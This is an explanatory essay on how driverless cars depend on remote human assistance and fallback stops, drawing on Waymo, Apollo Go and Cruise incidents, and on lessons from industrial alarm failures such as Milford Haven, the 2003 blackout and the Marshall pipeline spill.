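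The Austin school district reported five more incidents in November after the corrective software update, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), and asked Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times. Waymo declined, according to the safety engineer Phil Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. The agent's mistake followed in January. The NTSB is also investigating another case from March 25, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*.

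On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a recall had solved the problem. The query replaces an evaluation the agency began in October 2025. Most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the correction, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency wants to know what caused them, so its inquiry could cover agents' answers as well as software.

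A query can lead to another recall, but it is not a finding that the correction failed. NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). But citations measure violations unevenly. Koopman points out that Austin found so many violations because its buses carry enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta depend on someone seeing the car.

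It is also unclear how Waymo's cars compare with human drivers, who pass stopped school buses fairly often. Waymo said after its update that its cars handled these situations better than people do. In early 2026, Koopman roughly estimated that they were perhaps ten times worse. Settling this would require counting how many stopped buses the cars encounter as well as how many they pass.

The NTSB's investigation remains open. Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would put it in 2027 or early 2028. The report may be the first public explanation of what the agent in Michigan saw.

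### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. But in some cases a car also sent a request to a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to proceed. Waymo had added this check as a precaution in the company's early days, and the check had worked in smaller outages.

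According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. They also sent so many confirmation requests at once that a backlog built up, and some cars waited in streets that were already jammed. Wang (2026) reported in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that the company's data showed nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes.

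That is roughly one long stop for every four or five dark signals crossed, although some cars may have stopped elsewhere. Most crossings therefore went well, and the cars could probably have handled many of the others without requesting help.

Waymo's stationary cars also delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. Someone had to retrieve a car manually at least 63 times, and in at least two of these cases the city's emergency crews moved it. These figures come from the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's (SFCTA) summary of a hearing that city supervisors held in March 2026.

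Calls to Waymo's separate telephone line for the emergency services were also delayed. City dispatchers called it 31 times and once waited 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had slowed its responses on this line too. The event that left cars blocking the road therefore also made it harder for firefighters to get them moved.

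Before Waymo published its explanation, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, considered three possible explanations in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The outage might have cut the cars' wireless connections, the cars might have rejected everything the agents suggested, or the company might have had a poor system for sorting and assigning more requests than its staff could handle. Waymo's account supports the third, at least in part. Smith also noticed robotaxis blocking each other. The order in which agents answer matters when this happens, because the car at the back can't move until they have answered the one at the front.

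Smith also questions whether a car that behaves this way belongs at Level 4. It does if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits. If it just pauses in a busy lane where a human driver wouldn't, Smith argues that it is closer to Level 3, because it relies on a person to respond.

### How a small shortage becomes a long queue

Queue arithmetic explains how a system that works well on most days can fail so suddenly. In this example, only the figure of 70 agents is real. If each request takes 30 seconds, 70 agents can answer 140 a minute.

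Suppose the fleet sends an average of 100 requests a minute on an ordinary day, and the requests have unrelated causes, such as a fallen branch in front of one car and a delivery van in front of another. Most minutes would then bring between about 80 and 120 requests, and fewer than 1 in 10,000 would bring more than 140. The agents would catch up almost immediately after such a minute. A manager looking at months of this data could reasonably conclude that the company had more staff than it needed.

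Now suppose a blackout adds 60 requests a minute, for a total of 160. Demand is only 14 percent above what the agents can handle, but the excess accumulates:

backlog after 30 minutes = (160 − 140) × 30 = 600 requests

delay for the next car = 600 ÷ 140 ≈ 4.3 minutes

A car that normally waits a few seconds now waits more than four minutes at a dark junction, even though every agent is working at full speed and answering correctly. If demand then falls back to 100 requests a minute, the agents need another 15 minutes to clear the backlog.

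The result depends heavily on how long each answer takes. If agents need 40 seconds instead of 30 because the scenes are dark and crowded, they can answer only 105 requests a minute. After half an hour, 1,650 requests are waiting and the delay is almost 16 minutes.

In practice the queue would level off, because a waiting car doesn't send new requests and the software may resolve some requests itself. But a stationary robotaxi also blocks a lane, and the cars stuck behind it request help too. Smith warns that handling the queue poorly can make delays spiral in this way, beyond what the staff shortage alone would cause.

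Planning for average demand works only while cars need help for unrelated reasons. Sharing agents between cities is efficient for the same reason, since a busy hour in Austin will often coincide with a quiet one in Phoenix. A blackout, flood or faulty software update gives hundreds of cars the same problem at once, so their requests no longer average out. A risk analyst would call this a common cause, like a single level sensor that feeds both a tank's alarm and its automatic shutdown. If the agents serve several cities, cars in unaffected cities may also have to wait.

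### Changes after the blackout

During the outage Waymo eventually suspended its service, instructed the cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. It has since changed the software so that it can send the whole fleet a message about a regional power cut. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management, told the March hearing that cars receiving this message don't need to contact remote assistance at traffic lights that have lost power.

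In the invented example, 10 more agents would only stop the backlog from growing. A message that removed the 60 extra requests would prevent the backlog and cost almost nothing. But cars would then cross dark junctions without a check that Waymo once thought worth having. More than 7,000 crossings in one day give some reason for confidence in the software, though Waymo hasn't published how many of them involved an agent's confirmation.

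The message also works only for a problem that the company has foreseen and noticed. After an earthquake, for example, the cars might send requests about damaged roads and collapsed walls, and no single instruction would resolve them all.

Waymo now also sorts problems by urgency, gives more training to the staff who answer the emergency line, and keeps a communication channel with the city open during large events. Sorting can put a car that is blocking an ambulance ahead of one on a quiet side street, but it doesn't shorten the queue.

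At the hearing, Waymo declined to say when it would increase its capacity to respond or to give its ratio of remote staff to cars, although it had published the worldwide numbers of its remote staff and cars two weeks earlier. City officials therefore can't judge whether it has enough people for the next large outage.

Zoox says it takes a different precaution, tracking how busy its remote staff are. If they are close to their limit, it calls in more people, transfers requests to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available to passengers. Reducing the fleet costs the company fares, but it lowers demand for remote help whatever the cause of the surge. The company has to do this early, because a car already waiting in a junction still needs an answer. This also won't help if the connection fails (the next section covers such failures, including an outage in Wuhan).

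## What happens when no human answers

If nobody answers a driverless car's request for help, or the connection fails before the car can send one, the car has to end the trip by itself. It aims for a minimal risk condition, which the international standards body ISO defines in *Intelligent transport systems — Minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) for automated driving* (2024) as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. ISO calls the driving that gets the car there a minimal risk manoeuvre. A Level 3 car performs one when its driver ignores a takeover request.

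The manoeuvre is meant to stop the car as safely as possible, even if a quicker stop is available. The car may break a traffic rule in the process, for example by stopping in its lane, and once the manoeuvre has begun the software can't return to normal driving automatically. ISO does not specify when a car must end the trip and start the manoeuvre, because the industry has not agreed on how to classify the possible triggers.

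### Where the car can stop

The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), an industry paper, describes parking outside the traffic lanes as preferable if the car can't finish its trip. ISO distinguishes two ways of stopping in a lane.

| Option | What the car must still be able to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finish the trip, perhaps more slowly | Drive normally on its backup systems | One of several overlapping sensors fails |
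| Leave the lane and park | Steer, brake, accelerate and respond to traffic | A fault leaves the car drivable, and the shoulder is free |
| Stop within the lane | Brake, stay between the lane markings and detect what is ahead | A fallen tree blocks both the road and the shoulder |
| Stop in a straight line | Brake without skidding and detect what is ahead | The car can no longer follow the lane |

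Parking demands the most of the car, which has to check the traffic beside and behind it and keep its power on until it gets there. A car 300 metres from a lay-by reaches it in 11 seconds at 100 km/h, but needs more than three and a half minutes in traffic moving at 5 km/h. If the main power supply has failed, the backup battery may run out before the car reaches the lay-by.

The consortium therefore wants every car to keep enough reserve power to brake to a stop from any speed it can reach, and to be able to stay stopped without power. If a failure completely disables the driving software, a separate vehicle function has to stop the car. ISO calls this a failure mitigation strategy and does not count it as a minimal risk manoeuvre.

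The best option also depends on how long the car will be stuck. Suppose that a car standing in a motorway lane has a 1 in 1,000 chance each minute that another vehicle hits it, and that driving on to the shoulder with a damaged sensor carries a 1 in 500 chance of a crash (both figures are invented):

chance of a collision in the lane = 1 − 0.999^(minutes in the lane)

The safety of a fallback designed to work without people can still depend on how quickly people arrive. If someone moves the car within a minute, stopping in the lane is safer than driving to the shoulder. If the car stays there for two minutes, the risks are equal, and after ten minutes stopping in the lane is about five times as dangerous. After two hours in the lane, the chance of a collision is 11 percent.

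### Why a plant has a safe state and a road often has none

Engineers design a plant's safety trip to put the plant into a state they chose in advance, without requiring a human response or a diagnosis of what went wrong. Typically, compressed air holds a shut-off valve open against a spring, which closes the valve if the trip releases the air or the air line breaks. In a pressurised-water reactor, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, so cutting the current drops the rods and stops the chain reaction.

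Some plants need more than an automatic shutdown to stay safe. A reactor core still produces about 6 percent of its full heat just after shutdown, and cooling systems have to carry that heat away. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically after an earthquake, but the tsunami then cut the power to their cooling systems and three cores melted.

A car has no safe state to default to, as a valve does when it closes. If it loses power at 120 km/h, it keeps rolling, and once it has stopped, its safety depends on where it is and what other drivers do. The two BlueCruise Fords in Texas and Pennsylvania both hit cars that were stationary in live lanes. A stopped car can also harm people elsewhere by delaying an ambulance.

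The definition of a minimal risk condition doesn't specify which stopping places are good enough. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium noted in 2019 that the definition contains no acceptance criteria, and Smith has spent four years pushing SAE International to add a minimum standard.

A draft UN regulation on automated driving has a similar gap. Manufacturers would have to report a car that failed to reach a "mitigated risk condition" when necessary. But SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal to amend the reporting rules, notes that they would not have to report a car that reached one in an unsafe place, which the draft doesn't define. A company could therefore report no failures even if its cars kept stopping in fast lanes. The United Nations (2026) circulated the regulation after receiving it on July 28, and it will count as adopted unless countries object within six months.

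### The Wuhan outage

On the evening of March 31, 2026, driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan, in central China. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said at least 100 cars were affected, Reuters reported in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

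According to TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026), some of the robotaxis stood in fast lanes or in the centre of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing. Police reported no injuries, but videos showed that other vehicles had hit some of them from behind.

*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) includes an interview with Lu Guanggu, a passenger whose car stopped on an elevated ring road. His 20-minute journey took nearly two hours. Customer service didn't answer his calls, and after about half an hour an automated message blamed a "network issue". He could open the doors but stayed inside because heavy traffic was passing. The car left the main carriageway only after the in-car SOS system responded.

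Another passenger pressed the emergency button repeatedly and was cut off each time, then called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). A different passenger got through with the button in about ten seconds and was able to get out, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

Police attributed the outage to a "system failure" in their preliminary statement, and Baidu gave no public explanation. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with Baidu's central system than suffered a fault in their driving software. An unnamed industry insider suggested that a safety self-check had stopped the cars as designed.

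If Zhu is right, the outage was a worse kind of common-cause failure than the San Francisco blackout, where remote staff were overloaded but could still answer. A lost connection can stop a hundred cars and also cut off the people who might move them. Zhu thought the cars should ideally have pulled over. Months earlier, Smith had said that he and Matt Wansley wanted companies and local officials to plan for lost communications, overwhelmed remote staff and too few retrieval crews.

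### The permit pause and the missing explanation

China then stopped issuing new permits for Level 4 vehicles, according to unnamed sources cited in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new tests or expand to new cities. Three government agencies told cities with such vehicles to review their safety and monitor them more closely. Baidu's service in Wuhan was suspended, but its rivals Pony AI and WeRide kept operating elsewhere.

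The review ended in late June and permitting gradually resumed in some cities, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). Apollo Go cars reappeared in Wuhan in July, some with safety drivers. By early August passengers could book rides in three districts, although people in one district reported long waits with no car available.

On April 2 a Wuhan transport official promised that the investigation's findings would be made public. On September 5 FintecDaily reported that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or what it had changed. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the fault could recur.

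Apollo Go cars that returned to Guangdong carried a card showing passengers where to find the emergency door release and the escape hammer, according to 王 (2026), in *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑*. This visible change helps passengers more than it improves the cars.

The same article describes the June draft of China's mandatory standard for Level 3 and 4 cars. The draft allows remote assistance but forbids the driving system from relying on it to drive the car. If the connection fails, the car must respond using its own systems, for example by making a minimal-risk stop. Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reported in August that the approved standard requires simulation, test-track and road tests.

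If the Wuhan cars stopped because they lost their connection, they may already have been doing roughly what the draft describes. In that case, the rule would help only if it made them leave the traffic lane where possible. Testing one car on a track would also miss much of the problem, because it takes many stopped cars to block a city or overwhelm a retrieval crew.

### The Cruise crash

Pulling over can do harm too. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her 20 feet, or 6 metres (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*). She survived with serious injuries.

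Engineers hired by Cruise found that the software had mistaken the collision for an impact on the side of the car. Moving out of traffic is usually sensible after a minor side impact. The software had also lost track of the woman, although her legs were visible to one of the car's cameras. The car reached nearly 8 mph during the pullover, which took only seconds, so remote staff had little chance to stop it.

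Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars that November and changed it so that the cars would stay still after a collision like this one. California had already suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a driver.

A plant's automatic trip can close a valve whatever caused the pressure to rise, but Cruise's fallback was safe only if the software had correctly identified what the car had hit. A car that moves with a person underneath may kill them, which is far worse than blocking a lane by staying still unnecessarily. After a collision with a person, or with something the software can't identify, the car should therefore stay still until someone confirms that it can move. This means the car depends on a human again, and the lane stays blocked until they answer.

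### The ambulance in Austin

Early on March 1, 2026, an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, came upon a Waymo car stopped sideways across the road. The car had been picking up a passenger nearby and had stopped while attempting a U-turn. Bystanders shouted at it to move, but it didn't respond.

Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* used a bystander's video to reconstruct what followed. A police officer arrived about 30 seconds into the video and scanned a QR code on the car to contact Waymo. About 30 seconds later he was in the driver's seat. He then needed almost another minute, with Waymo's help, to switch off the automation and drive the car into a parking garage.

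Waymo said the episode lasted less than three minutes. The ambulance took another route, and police said the delay had no serious consequences. The officer followed the procedure in Waymo's guide for emergency responders, so in that sense human intervention worked. But it took him away from a shooting, and he spent most of his time gaining control of a car that a human driver could have moved as soon as someone shouted.

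A temporary stop during normal driving is not a minimal risk manoeuvre, and ISO's standard doesn't say how long a car may hesitate before it has to begin one. A car can therefore block a road without starting its fallback.

Mary Ellen Carroll, San Francisco's head of emergency management, said at the hearing on the December blackout that responders were becoming "a default roadside assistance for these vehicles", as Gioino reported, and called the arrangement untenable.

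### Cars that people on the scene can direct

In *When Stopping Fails* (2026), Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues argue that a car should be able to take directions from people around it. A police officer could wave it forward or tell it to pull over without first contacting the company. The car would have to recognise the gesture or words, judge whether the person had the authority to direct it, and check that the requested movement was safe.

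Their case rests on 11 publicly documented incidents. In one, about ten robotaxis stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach in 2023 and blocked its narrow streets. In another, cars in Austin pulled over during severe weather in 2024 but partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. Someone at the scene could probably have seen a better place for those cars within seconds.

Directions from someone at the scene might also have helped in Wuhan. If the driving software was still working, as Zhu believed, a car that could interpret gestures without a connection might have obeyed an officer's signal to pull over. Such directions wouldn't help a car whose computer or steering had failed.

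The incidents are better evidence for the problem than for the proposed remedy. Tandon and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small and that companies and public bodies report such events inconsistently. Their table of stopping incidents also includes a car driving without headlights, a delivery robot that blocked a fire engine, and the Cruise crash, in which the worst harm came from moving again after a stop. They don't test whether a car that took directions would have prevented any of the incidents.

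The technology is promising but unproven in emergencies. One system the paper reviews recognised traffic controllers' gestures almost 97 percent of the time and took about 0.6 seconds, but it was tested in controlled conditions on a limited set of standard gestures. It is unclear how well such systems would work in smoke or bad weather, or when something partly hides the controller. Models that follow spoken instructions have also mostly been tested in simulated or constrained settings.

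Recognising a gesture is also easier than knowing whether to obey it. Suppose a car passes 1,000 people who are waving at friends or hailing taxis for every officer who is directing traffic, and mistakes 3 percent of them for someone with authority (again, invented figures). It would then respond to about 30 people without authority for every officer. The paper therefore recommends that the software estimate its confidence in both the gesture and the person's authority before the car acts.

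A narrower version would let anyone ask a stopped car to make way, but the car would move only a few metres, at walking pace, after checking that nobody was in front of it or underneath. That would limit the harm a prankster could do. Moving would still be the wrong response after a crash like Cruise's, unless the car could detect a person trapped beneath it.

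## Alarms in industrial control rooms

An alarm in a plant is like a takeover request in a car, because a person has to act on it within a limited time. But a Level 3 car issues only one kind of request, and the driver always responds by taking the controls. A refinery operator may be responsible for thousands of different alarms, each with its own response, and many can sound at once.

### How engineers design an alarm

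For each alarm, engineers have to choose the limit at which it sounds, its priority, the action the operator should take and the time allowed for that action. They should decide on the action first, because a condition that the operator can't or doesn't need to act on should be recorded in a log rather than shown on the alarm screen.

The limit depends on how much time the action takes. Engineers work backwards from the point at which the automatic trip will shut the process down:

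alarm limit = trip limit − fastest likely rate of rise × time needed to respond

Suppose a reactor trips at 180°C and its temperature can rise by 2 degrees a minute. The operator needs 15 minutes to find the cause and open a cooling valve, and the cooling takes 5 minutes to work, so the alarm should sound at 140°C. But if the temperature sometimes drifts up to 142°C in normal operation, the alarm will also sound when nothing is wrong. Raising the limit to 145°C would prevent these false alarms but leave only 17.5 minutes for a response that takes 20. The engineers would do better to steady the temperature or make the cooling automatic.

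A reading that hovers around its limit can set off the same alarm dozens of times an hour, which engineers call chattering. They usually prevent it with a deadband, a gap between the value that triggers the alarm and the value that clears it. For example, an alarm that sounds at 140°C might clear only when the temperature falls below 137°C. Engineers can also delay an alarm by a few seconds to filter out brief spikes, but this leaves operators less time to respond.

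Priority determines which alarm the operator should answer first. It should reflect how bad the consequences of not responding would be and how soon they would follow. ISA-18.2, the International Society of Automation's alarm management standard, suggests making about 80 percent of alarms low priority, 15 percent medium and 5 percent high. If half of the alarms are high priority, the label doesn't help the operator choose between them.

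The operator also needs to know what to do. IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, includes a documented response for every alarm among its lessons from the Milford Haven explosion described below. Without one, an operator has to work out the response while the time budget is running down. (A plant that wants credit for the response in its risk calculations has to write it down anyway.)

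### How many alarms one person can handle

The most widely used benchmarks, from ISA-18.2 and the equipment users' handbook EEMUA 191, apply to each operator rather than to the whole control room.

| Situation | Alarm rate | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Normal running | 1 every 10 minutes, or about 150 a day | Very likely acceptable |
| Normal running | 2 every 10 minutes, or about 300 a day | The most an operator can manage |
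| Normal running | More than 1 a minute | Very likely unacceptable |
| First 10 minutes after a major upset | Fewer than 10 | Should be manageable |
| First 10 minutes after a major upset | 20 to 100 | Hard to cope with |
| First 10 minutes after a major upset | More than 100 | Excessive, and operators will probably stop using the alarms |

An alarm flood usually means more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes for one operator. Analysts often consider the flood over when the rate drops below 5 alarms in 10 minutes.

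Daily averages can hide alarm floods. An operator who gets 140 alarms in a day meets the benchmark for normal running, even if 100 of them came within 10 minutes. ISA-18.2 therefore also recommends that operators spend less than 1 percent of their time in a flood. That still allows almost 88 hours a year, and those hours are likely to include the plant's most serious failures, because these affect many readings at once. If a large pump stops, for example, flow and pressure drop downstream and the level rises in the tank that feeds the pump. Each of these changes can set off several alarms.

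The benchmarks are rules of thumb because alarms differ in how much work they require. An operator can easily handle ten alarms that all require operating the same valve, but three that each require a difficult diagnosis may be too many.

### Milford Haven: 275 alarms in 11 minutes

On the morning of July 24, 1994, a thunderstorm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales and started a fire in one of its units. Operators kept another unit, the catalytic cracker, running. Liquid flowed into a distillation column and could not get out because an outlet valve in that unit had stuck shut, although the control system showed the valve as open.

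The column filled and overflowed into the flare system, which burns off excess gas. The drum that separates liquid from the gas filled too. Liquid then surged into a corroded pipe leading to the flare, and the pipe broke. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded early that afternoon, injuring 26 people, none of them seriously.

In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. That is 125 per operator in 10 minutes, more than 12 times the usual threshold for an alarm flood. Even if each operator had needed only 10 seconds to read an alarm and decide what to do, together they could have dealt with 132, fewer than half. Among so many alarms, the operators missed the warning that the flare drum was filling up.

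Better alarm priorities would have helped the operators find that warning, but they might still have struggled to find its cause. According to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, the control panel graphics did not give an overview of the process. The operators needed to compare how much liquid was entering the column with how much was leaving, but they had separate screens for different parts of the plant, and one of the readings was wrong.

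HSE also criticised the attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. Operators can recognise that they have lost track of the process without reading 275 alarms, and they can shut a unit down without knowing what is wrong with it. A company could require them to do so whenever they lose track, but it would have to accept some expensive shutdowns that later proved unnecessary.

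### The 2003 blackout: no alarms at all

On August 14, 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, froze, and the operators' screens showed no sign of it. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* reconstructs the events of that afternoon.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | The last valid alarm reaches the control room |
| 14:27 | A high-voltage line disconnects and reconnects without setting off an alarm |
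| 14:32 | AEP, a neighbouring company, calls FirstEnergy about the line |
| 14:41 | The server running the alarm software fails, and a backup takes over |
| 14:54 | The backup server fails |
| 15:05 | A high-voltage line touches a tree and disconnects |
| 15:08 | Computer staff restart the main server, but the alarm software stays frozen |
| 15:32 | A second line touches a tree and disconnects |
| 15:41 | A third line, the one AEP had called about, disconnects for good |
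| 15:42 | A control room operator tells the computer staff about the alarm problem |

Shortly before 16:06 a fourth major line failed, and the outage spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario. It left 50 million people without power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*.

A quiet alarm screen can mean that all is well or that the alarm system is broken. FirstEnergy's operators could not tell which, because nobody had set up the system to raise an alarm if the alarm software itself failed. They assumed the grid was healthy and used their outdated information to dismiss reports from outside. When AEP called about its end of the line, the operator decided that the report was inaccurate or irrelevant. Staff at a nuclear plant and at FirstEnergy's own eastern control centre also called about lines that seemed to have disconnected.

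The alarm program was still frozen when it moved to the backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Both servers failed from the same cause, which risk analysts call a common-cause failure. The computer staff received automatic pages about both servers but did not tell the control room. After restarting the main server, they ran diagnostics, which showed that all the expected programs were running. Nobody asked the operators whether alarms were appearing again.

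The operators could have managed without alarms if they had known the alarms weren't working. The rest of the system was still collecting valid data, so they could have checked the lines screen by screen, though slowly. At times that afternoon, a screen that normally refreshed every 1 to 3 seconds took up to 59 seconds. Paper charts on the wall had also gone flat because the computer driving their pens had stopped, but there is no sign that anyone noticed.

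The regional grid coordinator, MISO, received alarms about FirstEnergy's equipment, but the alarms identified only a circuit breaker, so staff had to look up which line it belonged to. They missed the alarm for the first line and learned of its loss only that evening. Alarms that named the line would have been much more useful.

FirstEnergy could have detected the fault with a simple watchdog, which sends a test alarm through the system at regular intervals and alerts someone if the alarm does not arrive. With a test every minute, the operators would have known about the fault by about 14:16, almost 50 minutes before FirstEnergy lost its first major line for good. Since 2018, North American grid standards have required operators to have an independent monitor that notifies them if their alarm processor fails.

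In *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), NERC, the North American grid reliability body, blames the blackout on the decisions and omissions of the people and organisations involved, not on a failed alarm processor. That seems fair, since FirstEnergy's alarm software had failed before and NERC found no formal procedure for the computer staff to warn operators when it did. But a watchdog that automatically detected the failure would have been more reliable than expecting operators to notice that alarms had stopped.

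### Three Mile Island: a misleading light

An indicator can work as designed and still mislead operators. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, on March 28, 1979, a relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling system and then stuck open, so cooling water kept escaping. A light in the control room went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but the light showed only whether the valve was receiving the electrical signal to open.

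A second reading, a high water level in one vessel, supported the operators' wrong diagnosis. They thought the cooling system was too full and cut back the emergency water that had started automatically, and part of the core melted.

More than 100 alarms sounded in the first few minutes of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, according to the commission that President Carter appointed to investigate, and the printer that recorded them fell more than two and a half hours behind. Coolant leaked through a relief valve that had stuck open for about 2 hours and 20 minutes, until a supervisor who had just arrived suggested closing a second valve. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then required plants to give operators a direct indication of whether relief valves were open or closed.

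### Marshall: 17 hours of explanations

At 5:58 p.m. on July 25, 2010, Enbridge's oil pipeline Line 6B burst in a wetland near Marshall, Michigan. Operators at the company's control centre in Edmonton, Canada, received alarms within seconds and had hours to diagnose them, but they learned of the leak only when someone called at 11:17 the next morning. By then about 843,000 gallons (3.2 million litres) of oil had escaped, and operators had pumped 81 percent of it into the broken pipe during two restarts.

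The pipe burst in the last minute of a planned shutdown, when pressures were already changing. The NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012) describes three pressure and equipment alarms that appeared almost together. Within five minutes, leak-detection software raised its most severe alarm because much less oil was leaving the line than entering it.

A specialist in the leak-detection software attributed the alarm to column separation, in which a bubble of vapour forms in a pipe that isn't completely full. Column separation and a rupture can look alike in a control room because both can lower the pressure and reduce the amount of oil that arrives. The leak alarm then cleared by itself, as it always did once the flow stopped, and the operators stopped worrying, although the pressure at Marshall stayed at zero.

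The next shift restarted the pipeline at 4:04 a.m., unaware of the evening's alarms. Enbridge's rules required operators to stop pumping if they could not resolve a column separation within 10 minutes. But a shift leader used a draft procedure that allowed more time, and the pumps ran for about an hour. Oil was entering the line at about 396,000 gallons an hour, and the terminal at the other end had received only 71,000 gallons. The operator told the terminal that the line either had drained or was leaking.

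A supervisor approved a second attempt, which lasted about half an hour and set off more leak alarms. Afterwards the operator said that something about it felt wrong.

On the third shift, an operator reviewed the records and found the previous evening's sudden pressure drop. A shift leader asked a regional manager whether to send someone to walk along the line. The manager did not think so, partly because nobody had called to report a leak, and was willing to allow a third restart. But residents had been calling the local emergency number about a strong smell since 9:25 p.m. Firefighters had searched for a gas leak and found none, and nobody from the control centre had contacted anyone in the area to check.

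A gas company employee finally called Enbridge about oil in a creek, and operators closed the valves on either side of the rupture within about a minute. Enbridge's emergency plan had assumed that the control centre would recognise a leak and close the valves within 8 minutes. It took about 17 hours, almost all of it spent on recognising the leak.

### Why more time did not help

At first, column separation was a reasonable guess. Line 6B had experienced three column separations in the previous year, and Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice* reports pipeline safety expert Richard Kuprewicz's estimate that 99 out of 100 leak alarms are false. But when the operators received much stronger evidence, they still explained it as column separation.

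Suppose that 1 leak alarm in 100 is real. Suppose also that after 10 minutes of pumping the pressure always stays near zero if the pipe has burst, but only 1 time in 20 if there is a vapour bubble (an invented figure). The chance of a rupture is then:

(0.01 × 1) ÷ (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.17

After an hour, less than a fifth of the oil had arrived. If such a shortfall was also 20 times as likely with a rupture as without one, the chance of a rupture rises to about 80 percent. The two signs are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but operators should have become more suspicious with every minute of pumping. The NTSB found other clues of a rupture. The land around Marshall was fairly flat, which makes column separation less likely, and leak alarms on this line were rare.

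Stopping the line for a false alarm would also have cost far less than missing a leak. Enbridge lost $13.2 million in revenue while the line was closed for about two months, or roughly $210,000 a day. Stopping for a whole day after each of 100 leak alarms would therefore have cost about $21 million. By October 2011, Enbridge estimated the cost of cleaning up this spill at $767 million. Stopping the pumps could not have prevented the first 19 percent of the spill, but the difference in cost is still a strong reason to send someone to look.

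In 1991, staff at the same Enbridge control centre had mistaken another rupture, in Minnesota, for column separation and instrument error, and pumped oil into the broken pipe for more than an hour. According to The Tyee (2012), the 10-minute rule came from that accident. It required operators to stop pumping if they could not resolve a problem within 10 minutes, whether or not they had diagnosed it correctly. By 2010, operators had become used to exceeding the limit, as one of them told investigators.

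Operators and their supervisors also deferred to the software analyst on decisions that were their own responsibility. Operators had the authority to stop the flow, while the analyst's job was only to judge whether an alarm was valid. The analyst on the second shift called the alarm false because column separation made the software unreliable, although the alarm was itself evidence against the diagnosis of column separation.

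### What companies and regulators changed

The main remedy for badly designed alarms is rationalisation. A team of engineers and operators goes through every alarm in the plant and asks what an operator would do if it sounded. If the answer is "nothing", the team removes the alarm. It also combines duplicates, sets priorities for the remaining alarms and records its reasons. This can take months at a large plant, and the team has to review the alarms again whenever the equipment changes.

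Removing useless alarms helps much more on quiet days than during floods, because many of the alarms in a flood would make sense if they sounded alone. Plants therefore also use suppression, which hides alarms that follow predictably from something the operator already knows. For example, if a pump is off, the software can hide its low-flow alarm. At Milford Haven, the plant would have had to remove or hide 92 percent of the final 275 alarms to bring the alarm rate for both operators down to the flood threshold.

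An engineer might reasonably suppress low-pressure alarms during a planned shutdown, when operators expect the pressure to fall. At Marshall, that rule would have hidden some of the first signs of the rupture, because the pipe burst during a planned shutdown. A safer rule would suppress the alarms only while the pressure followed the pattern of a normal shutdown.

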